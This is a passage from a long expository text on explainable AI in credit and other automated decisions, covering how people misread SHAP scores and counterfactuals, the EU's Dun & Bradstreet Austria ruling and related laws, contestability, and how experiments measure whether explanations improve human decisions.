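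A designer can reduce this problem by asking people what they would do next instead of which card they prefer. Suppose the loan applicant gets a card with her SHAP scores and reads the −20 for debt as the points she would gain by paying it all off. She might say that this would still leave her short of 50, so she won't bother. The designer would learn from a paper card that the chart could lead her to give up on a loan she could get.

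## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The applicant reads the bank's letter with no researcher there to correct a misunderstanding. When she reads that a debt of 5 would have got her the loan, she may conclude that debt was the main reason for the refusal, or that her late payment hardly mattered. Neither conclusion follows from that statement, so she may believe something false about the model even though the statement is true and she understood it correctly.

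### What people wrongly infer

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this happens. They recruited 200 adults in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms or none. Participants saw predictions of whether somebody was at high risk of a chronic disease, with four kinds of explanation, each for a different person and disease:

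- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect. The models were simple enough to read directly, so Xuan and colleagues knew that the explanations were faithful and that any mistakes were the participants'.

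On the settled statements, 85% of participants were right about the map, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Participants did much worse on the open statements. The counterfactual had the best result, with only 39% recognising that they couldn't infer the answer. The map and the bar chart were the easiest explanations to understand, but more people over-interpreted them than the counterfactual. Participants who did well on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the open ones. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

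Each explanation came with only one statement of each kind, so some of the differences between explanations may be due to the wording. People also rarely answer "impossible to infer" outside an exam. Someone who knows that body weight affects diabetes will naturally use that knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. A loan applicant will do the same with what she knows about banks, but the model may not work the way she expects.

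Chromik and colleagues found that people without technical training who saw explanations like SHAP's felt they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after being asked to apply what they had learned. Xuan and colleagues note that these participants also drew general conclusions from explanations of single outputs. The loan applicant might tell her brother that a late payment takes off 15 points, because that was its SHAP score in her case. If he owes 10, it would take off 10 points in his.

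Two experiments by Bove and colleagues, summarised by Xuan and colleagues, suggest ways to help people understand explanations. Adding contextual information to feature scores made people feel that they understood the scores better. Showing several counterfactuals instead of one improved both measured understanding and satisfaction. The second result is more useful because it measures understanding rather than the feeling of it, which Chromik's participants also had. However, Bove and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a counterfactual, which is easier than deciding what to do about it.

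Giving the applicant several counterfactuals would at least make it harder to believe that only debt mattered. Xuan and colleagues also recommend stating an explanation's limits, though they did not test this. The bank could add, "This is one of several changes that would have been enough. It does not show which facts counted most against you."

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

People in the European Union can go to court over an explanation they can't use. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

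CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, she took the city to court, and the judges asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to tell her.

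The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must explain to the person "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026), including which of her data were used in the assessment and how. According to the court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it.

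Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation would achieve this, because an ordinary person could not follow either. Many applicants could follow the three-feature loan formula if the bank printed it, but few real scoring models are that short.

The Court also remarked that a national court could accept a different kind of explanation, one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. They were the least misleading explanations in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, although almost half the participants did not understand even what the counterfactuals showed. The remark does not specify which change the company should describe when several would have been enough, as for the loan applicant.

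Some national courts had previously asked for less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its model gave to features across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights resemble the bar chart that participants in Xuan and colleagues' study often over-interpreted. They also don't show how the agency used CK's own data, so disclosing only the weights seems hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment.

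Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company can't withhold the information on this ground from the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. CK may therefore never see some of the information herself, but a judge can examine it for her. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court also held that Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which generally denied people access to information that would endanger a trade secret, was incompatible with EU law.

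### Three rights to an explanation

EU law now contains three overlapping rights:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, a review | 20 November 2026 |
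| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, if no other EU law gives the right | A clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | August 2026 or December 2027 (open to argument) |

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court made it harder for lenders to avoid the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign each refusal. As Górski explains, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this dispute because the assessment need only involve automated processing. A consumer can ask about the logic and risks of that processing, and about its significance and effects on the decision.

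Górski points out that nobody knows exactly what this entitles the consumer to. It could be anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, he expects courts to interpret the two together. If they do, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment will probably help settle what lenders must tell consumers.

Article 86 of the AI Act matters more outside lending. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that the directive governs credit scoring instead. Article 86 covers listed high-risk systems, including tools for recruitment, education and public benefits. A rejected job applicant may need it because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply when an employer makes the final choice personally.

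It is unclear whether that job applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and, as The National Law Review reported that month, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that its original date still stands. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An employer could therefore argue that nobody can rely on the article before December 2027.

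Górski doubts that technical explanations can satisfy any of these laws in substance. He calls them a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally and consumers learn nothing they can use. He argues that we expect a judge to give reasons for a decision, not an account of which neurons fired, and that a bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

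A statement of the facts would help, since the applicant could check it. The comparison with judges is weaker. A judge's reasons have to support the ruling by themselves, so a higher court can review them whatever the judge privately thought. A bank can refuse credit for many reasons, and it could write a plausible justification that has little to do with what its model did. The Court's phrase "actually applied" rules this out, so a bank still needs a faithful account of the model before it writes its reasons.

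### What it takes to overturn a decision

Even if the applicant gets a faithful explanation and understands it, she may still be unable to show that the bank was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and looks for a change that would lead to approval, while one contesting the refusal suspects that it is a mistake and looks for evidence that would overturn it.

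They judge mistakes by the bank's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it sets a threshold $\tau$ for the probability of repayment. The correct decision on the evidence, $d(x)$, is to approve anyone whose true features $x$ give a probability above $\tau$. The bank's actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, depends on its model's estimate and on the recorded features $\tilde x$, and either may be wrong. The applicant has grounds for reversal if she can show that

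$$\hat d(\tilde x)\neq d(x).$$

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations, even combined with sound common sense, don't let a person show that the decision about them was wrong. The loan model illustrates their theorem about counterfactuals. A customer with an income of 50, a debt of 21 and one late payment scores 39, and the bank refuses him. His counterfactual is a debt of 20, which would give him 50 points and the loan. He objects that two people who are so alike should get the same decision. If he is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the person who owes 20. The bank can therefore accept his argument and still refuse him the loan.

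Similar theorems cover LIME and anchors. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers someone's chance of approval, and this makes no sense, the model must be wrong for some inputs close to that person's, provided LIME's line fits the model well enough. The model's estimate for that person may still be right. Common sense can also be mistaken, since a lender can have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

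*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a weaker requirement, under which a person can contest a decision if she has enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The customer who owes 21 can't prove that he deserves a loan, but a drop of 11 points for an extra thousand euros of debt seems a fair reason to ask a human to review the decision.

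Counterfactuals are strongest when they show that a decision depended on something it should not have. Huang and Grote's example is "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Such a counterfactual doesn't have to be the nearest one, because the candidate can object to the role of race even if one more year of experience would also have got him an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their theorems don't count against this use of counterfactuals.

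Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who checked race and sex separately would miss this. With five features that the employer should not use, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each feature has only one alternative value. The employer also chooses which counterfactuals to send. One about gaining more experience would satisfy many candidates and conceal the role of race and sex in the decision.

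Sometimes a person can also use a counterfactual to show that a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model rates a vegan patient as being at high risk of chronic fatigue because of his diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it. To object, he has to know how diet, iron and his illness are related, and many patients wouldn't know this.

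### When the bank has the wrong debt

Now suppose that the loan applicant really owes 5, and the bank's record says 25 because it never registered a repayment of 20. With the correct figure, she would score 50 and get the loan. She doesn't know about the error, and whether she discovers it depends on what the letter contains:

| Information in the letter | What she could notice |
|---|---|
| An income of 65 would have been enough | Nothing |
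| A debt of 5 would have been enough | She already owes only 5 |
| SHAP score for debt: −20 | Perhaps that this is a lot for someone with little debt |
| Anchor: debt above 20 and at least one late payment | She doesn't owe more than 20 |
| Values used: income 35, debt 25, one late payment | The debt is wrong |

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it included that ratio. They conclude that the bank should ask her to confirm her record. This takes little effort, requires no explanation method, and could happen before the decision. It works less well for features that people can't recognise, such as a rating bought from another company.

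To overturn the refusal, the loan applicant needs proof that she owes 5 and evidence that the correct figure would change the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues show that these are enough if the model is right. The bank can hardly deny that the model is right, because it relied on the model to refuse her.

If she really owes 15, correcting the record raises her score only to 40, which isn't enough. She could also cite a fact that the model doesn't use, such as the new job that will raise her income to 45. With both changes she would score 50. If a fact is unrelated to any of the model's features, the bank can't use the score to assess it, and she has to persuade a person.

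Freiesleben and colleagues justify using extra evidence with a theorem that the best possible decisions based on more information contain no more mistakes on average. This is true if the bank lends to everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail with a stricter threshold. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves 100 people who each have a 92% chance. It can expect eight mistakes. New evidence divides them into 50 people who are certain to repay and 50 with an 84% chance. The bank refuses the second 50, of whom 42 would have repaid, so it now makes 42 mistakes. It may still prefer this result, because a default costs it more than a lost customer. An applicant can still benefit from submitting new evidence about herself, but more information won't necessarily make the bank fairer to people like her.

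Their other possible ground is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains its model ten times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and six versions refuse her while four approve. If she should get the loan, six are wrong, and if she shouldn't, four are, so at least 40% of the versions are wrong about her. This shows that the bank's procedure is unreliable in her case. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, all six versions that refused her are right. The disagreement seems a better reason for a human review than for automatic approval.

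### Letting people test the model

A person affected by a model's decision could find out more by querying the model directly. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a right to submit changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the model's internals. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access for a limited set of inputs, and Huang and Grote want people to be allowed a limited number of queries.

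A single query would help the applicant whose debt the bank recorded incorrectly. She enters her income, debt and late payment as she believes them to be, and the model returns 50 instead of 20. She now knows that at least one of the bank's records differs from hers, and she didn't have to guess which one. Interactive explanations also increased people's objective understanding of a university admissions algorithm in a study by Cheng and colleagues, which Xuan and colleagues summarise.

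Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the difference, since strong cases are more likely to reach court and obtain evidence. The coding is also a problem, because one researcher did all of it and because Stewart counted borderline cases as partial access if people could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases to begin with. The figures show that people rarely win without evidence, but not how many more would win if they could test the model.

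Access to evidence was not always enough, either. In six cases about online platforms, people obtained full information about the algorithm but still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Companies have reasons to limit testing. With enough queries, someone could copy the model or infer private information about other people from it. Applicants could also learn which details to change to get a better score, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people would find this easiest. Limiting queries reduces these risks but makes it important to choose queries well. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers who know the law and the model help applicants choose, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient would not have thought to mention, though this would cost far more than an automatic letter.

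According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to this kind of testing, because they can't contest a decision without it. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't go that far. Its remark about varying the data concerns information that a company provides, so the company would still choose the variation.

If a company allows testing, the applicant can see what the model would do with other inputs, and so detect a wrong record or a dependence on her sex. But like the designer, she can't learn from these tests whether the model is right about people like her.

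### Fewer appeals

An explanation can also make people less inclined to contest a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at two Dublin universities. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had used AI and ruled against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

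Explaining how the AI worked and explaining how it had reached its recommendation both increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the first explanation and 4.33 with the second.

The researchers attribute the increase in trust partly to a sense that the procedure was fair, but mainly to feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Feeling respected has some value to a person who has lost a case, but the participants were only imagining a ruling. Someone who has actually lost custody of a child or a large sum of money may be harder to reassure.

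When explanations discourage appeals, courts save time and money, and so do people who had no chance of winning, but people with good grounds for appeal lose out. The release does not report whether the imagined rulings were sound, so its figures can't show which of these appeals the explanations discouraged. It is concerning that a general account of how the AI works lowered people's intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation, because the general account gives them almost no way to judge the ruling in their own case. Most of the drop therefore probably did not come from people examining the reasons and finding them convincing, and a false but courteous explanation might have worked just as well.

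An experiment could separate the two effects by planting a factual error, such as a wrong date or sum, in half of the rulings. The error should be one that a careful reader of the explanation could spot. A court that wants just outcomes should hope that explanations reduce appeals against the sound rulings and increase appeals against the flawed ones. If explanations reduced both equally, they would benefit the court but harm the people it had wronged.

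Decision-makers may also prefer not to know the reasons. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders with an AI that predicted the risk of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so participants seem to have been avoiding knowledge of discrimination in particular. A lender with the same incentive would have little reason to look for the counterfactual that a rejected borrower most needs, which is a reason to let borrowers or an auditor ask the questions.

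## Testing whether an explanation improves decisions

A loan officer who reads why the applicant scored 20 still has to decide whether to uphold or override the refusal. Even if the explanation is faithful to the model and easy to understand, the officer may decide no better than with the score alone. Testing this requires an experiment that checks decisions made with the explanation, and decisions made with only the score, against the true outcomes.

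### Who sees what

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's widely cited ranking of tests. The most specific tests, which also take the most resources, have real users do their real task. Tests that take fewer resources either give people a simplified task or calculate some property of the explanation without involving people.

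For a real test, the bank would have loan officers judge past applications whose outcomes it knows. It knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the results may not hold for applicants the model usually refuses.

The researcher assigns each officer at random to one of at least three conditions:

- **No AI:** the officer sees only the application.
- **Advice without explanation:** the officer also sees the model's recommendation.
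- **Advice with explanation:** the officer sees the recommendation and the reasons for it.

If officers chose their own condition, the ones who picked explanations might simply be more careful people.

A test of whether explanations improve decisions needs a group that gets AI advice without an explanation, as well as a group with no AI and a group that gets both. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 people online whether the fat content of photographed meals was above a given percentage. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points, but 22 of those came from the advice.

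The simulated model in this experiment was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw explanations would have done about as well by copying all of the model's answers. Readers can't tell this from the three groups' results alone, so a report of such an experiment has to include the model's own accuracy.

A fourth group can get a sham explanation, to check whether the explanation's content matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. In that experiment, heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for real heatmaps.

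Guo and colleagues also advise checking beforehand how much an explanation could help. If 95% of the applicants in the test repaid, an officer who approved everyone would be right 95% of the time, and even a perfect explanation could add only 5 percentage points. They prove that a perfectly rational person who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it contains no new information. Such an explanation can help real officers only if they overlook or misjudge something in the file. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest first testing some people without explanations. If these people already use nearly everything in the file, the researcher should look for a different task.

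### What to measure

The experiment should report five things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right.
- **Agreement with correct advice** is the share of the model's right answers that people accept.
- **Error recovery** is the share of the model's wrong answers that people replace with the right one.
- **Time** is how long each decision takes, including reading the explanation.
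- **Complementary performance** means that people and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the model's wrong answer gets the right one, so error recovery and overreliance add up to 100%. With more options, people can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so the total can be lower.

Reading explanations takes time that officers could spend on other things. If it takes two minutes per application, the bank should ask whether a two-minute call to the applicant would improve decisions more.

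*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker standard than complementary performance, requiring only that decisions made with human involvement be better than the model's alone. People could meet this standard and still do worse than they would have without the model.

In many experiments, people decide once before they see the model's advice and again afterwards, so researchers can see who changed their mind. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep the right answer when the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because agreement then doesn't show whether the person relied on the model (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

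Studies count "overreliance" in different ways. Suppose an officer already wants to refuse a good applicant, the model also recommends refusal, and the officer refuses. The traditional measure counts this as overreliance because the officer accepted wrong advice, but the newer measures leave it out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten took the traditional view, ten took the newer one and two took a third. Rates of overreliance from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

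Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step procedure. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no independent first step, and that people may stick with their first answer. Deciding first can also make people think harder about the advice. If the bank's software shows the score as soon as an officer opens a file, the experiment should do the same.

### What average accuracy leaves out

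Suppose that people with advice alone accept 90% of the model's correct answers and recover 20% of its errors. With an explanation, they accept 95% and recover 10%. If the model is right with probability $p$, agreement with correct advice is $c$ and error recovery is $r$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,c+(1-p)\,r.$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time, advice alone gives $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$. The other results follow in the same way:

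| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 60% |
| Advice without explanation | 76% | 62% |
| Advice with explanation | 78% | 61% |

The explanation seems to improve decisions with the better model and harm them with the worse one, but people respond to it in exactly the same way in both cases. They accept more advice, whether right or wrong, so their accuracy moves closer to the model's. With a model that is right two thirds of the time, all three figures would be the same.

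People also become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation, they accept 90% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice, a gap of 10 points. With it, they accept 95% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice, a gap of 5 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they judge when to follow it. An explanation that only made people follow advice more often would have much the same effect as telling them to trust the model.

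The explanation also changes which kinds of mistakes people make. In 1,000 decisions with the better model, it leads them to overrule 40 correct recommendations instead of 80, but to accept 180 errors instead of 160. Although they make 20 fewer mistakes in total, the explanation does more harm than good if accepting an error does more than twice as much damage as overruling correct advice.

With the better model, people would be more accurate if they always followed its advice. If they accepted 90% of its correct answers, they would have to correct more than 40% of its errors to be more accurate than the model. With the worse model, people are more accurate than it is in both conditions, but this is complementary performance only if they are also more accurate than they would be without AI. If people alone are right 65% of the time, the bank would be better off without the model.

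How often people agree with a model is even less informative than their accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a model that gives seven right answers and three wrong ones. Someone who follows seven of the ten could be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which seven they follow.

### How large a difference, and how many people

Experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, so researchers often convert results to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

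$$d=\frac{\text{mean with explanation}-\text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose each officer judges 50 applications. Officers given only the advice get 38 right on average, and those also given an explanation get 39, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Then $d=(39-38)/5=0.2$. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means a random officer with the explanation would outscore a random officer without it about 56% of the time.

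The measure lets researchers combine results from loans, X-rays and hotel reviews, but it doesn't show whether a difference matters. If the officers' scores varied twice as much, the same extra correct decision would give a $d$ of 0.1. The bank still needs to know how many decisions improved and how much those improvements were worth.

Detecting a small difference takes a large experiment. A researcher needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants in total. Split into three equal groups, a sample of that size is enough to detect a $d$ of about 0.4 with the same reliability. Raees and Papangelis don't report how many experiments were too small, and some may have gained precision by testing each person in several conditions. Still,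 when an experiment of this size finds no significant effect, a small benefit or harm remains possible.

The 6-point gain from explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is less certain than it appears, because only 19 people got advice without an explanation and the significance test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

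### Measuring something other than decisions

Asking people whether they trust an explanation or find it helpful is easier than scoring their decisions. But trust is an attitude, and it can change independently of reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an officer with a long queue may follow a model they distrust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were almost ten times more likely to trust a biased model after seeing misleading explanations than after seeing truthful ones.

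Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings of qualities such as trust or confidence. The review included only experiments that also measured behaviour, so it can't show how often researchers rely on ratings alone. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

Another shortcut is to ask people to predict the model's output from its explanation. This is a proxy task, an easier stand-in for the real one. Buçinca and colleagues compared this proxy with the real task using two kinds of explanation for the meals, four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the model had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the model would decide. In the other, described above, participants judged the meals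 themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the model | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Right when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

On the proxy task, people preferred the similar meals, but when they made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Yet they caught fewer of the model's errors with the ingredient lists than with similar meals. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the model equally well with both explanations. Overall accuracy would not have revealed it either, because it works out at about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists.

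Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict what the model will do, but they can judge a meal while ignoring the explanation. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as participants had on the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so designers who test users this way may see them read more carefully than they would in practice.

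Asking people to predict the model's output is a fair test of an explanation when prediction is their goal, as it is for a designer who wants to know which applicants will get a baffling refusal. For other purposes, Liao, Zhang and colleagues recommend simplified tasks that preserve what users need. For example, officers who must decide when to doubt the model could use its explanations to identify its low-confidence outputs.

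### Stakes, error rates and participants

Online participants may lose nothing by clicking through a task, even when the same mistakes by a loan officer would cost a bank money. Researchers can pay a bonus for good decisions, but many don't report one. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and some of these bonuses rewarded luck or just finishing a survey. Eight papers did not mention incentives at all, 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers told participants about the payment scheme.

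Bonuses don't have a predictable effect. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust. But participants still need to know what counts as a good decision. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan. The bank should lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. But participants who are paid for each correct prediction should approve someone with a 60% chance. If the researcher judged them by the bank's profits, their sensible decisions would look like poor ones.

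*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but only ten of those 39 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision.

Unrealistic error rates are harder to avoid. If the bank's model is wrong once in 20 cases, a participant who judges 24 applications will see about one error, which is too few to measure that person's error recovery. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated model wrong on six of the 24 meals. Neither review counts how often researchers use unrealistic error rates. However, seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used simulated AI, which lets researchers choose the rate.

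A researcher can justify including extra errors by reporting agreement with correct advice and error recovery separately. The bank can then put these figures into the accuracy formula with its own model's error rate. The result is only an estimate, because people may respond differently to a model that is rarely wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones.

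Finally, participants are rarely the people who will use the system. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used laypeople or online workers, and about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professionals are hard to recruit. In a fraud detection study described by AIhub, analysts had to take time from their daily work. A bank could start with online participants to find confusing wording, but its loan officers' knowledge of lending would change how they use the advice and the explanation.

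## What experiments with members of the public found

Experiments with online workers and students are usually too small to detect a modest benefit, so it helps to combine them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all with decisions that were either right or wrong. The differences below are standardised mean differences in accuracy, and a positive number means accuracy was higher with explained advice.

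| Explained advice compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice without explanation | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar cases and other examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

For the loan officers in the earlier example, who each judged 50 applications, a difference of 0.52 would mean two or three more correct decisions, and a difference of 0.09 would mean less than half of one. The two comparisons come from partly different studies, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.09 reliably.

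Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The average benefit was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the 17 low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 and just misses statistical significance. The average benefit could be small or zero.

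The results by type can't show which kind of explanation works best, because the differences between types were not significant and each type's average comes from a different mix of tasks, models and participants. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and a real harm. Haag also counted anchors as counterfactuals, although the two answer different questions. Classification accuracy is a poor test of a counterfactual meant to tell an applicant how to get a loan.

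Two other reviews compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 on average. The combination beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but did worse when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

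In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. This gain is measured against people with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the advice and does not necessarily contradict Haag. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers treat this result as exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

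### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

The small average benefit could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they do some good and some harm. An experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made this question central. They had noticed that earlier successes came from tasks at which the AI was much better than people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people given the AI's advice with explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%. People could have become more accurate just by agreeing with such an AI more often.

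Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, about 100 for each version of each task. Participants earned money for every correct answer, and those judging reviews got a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

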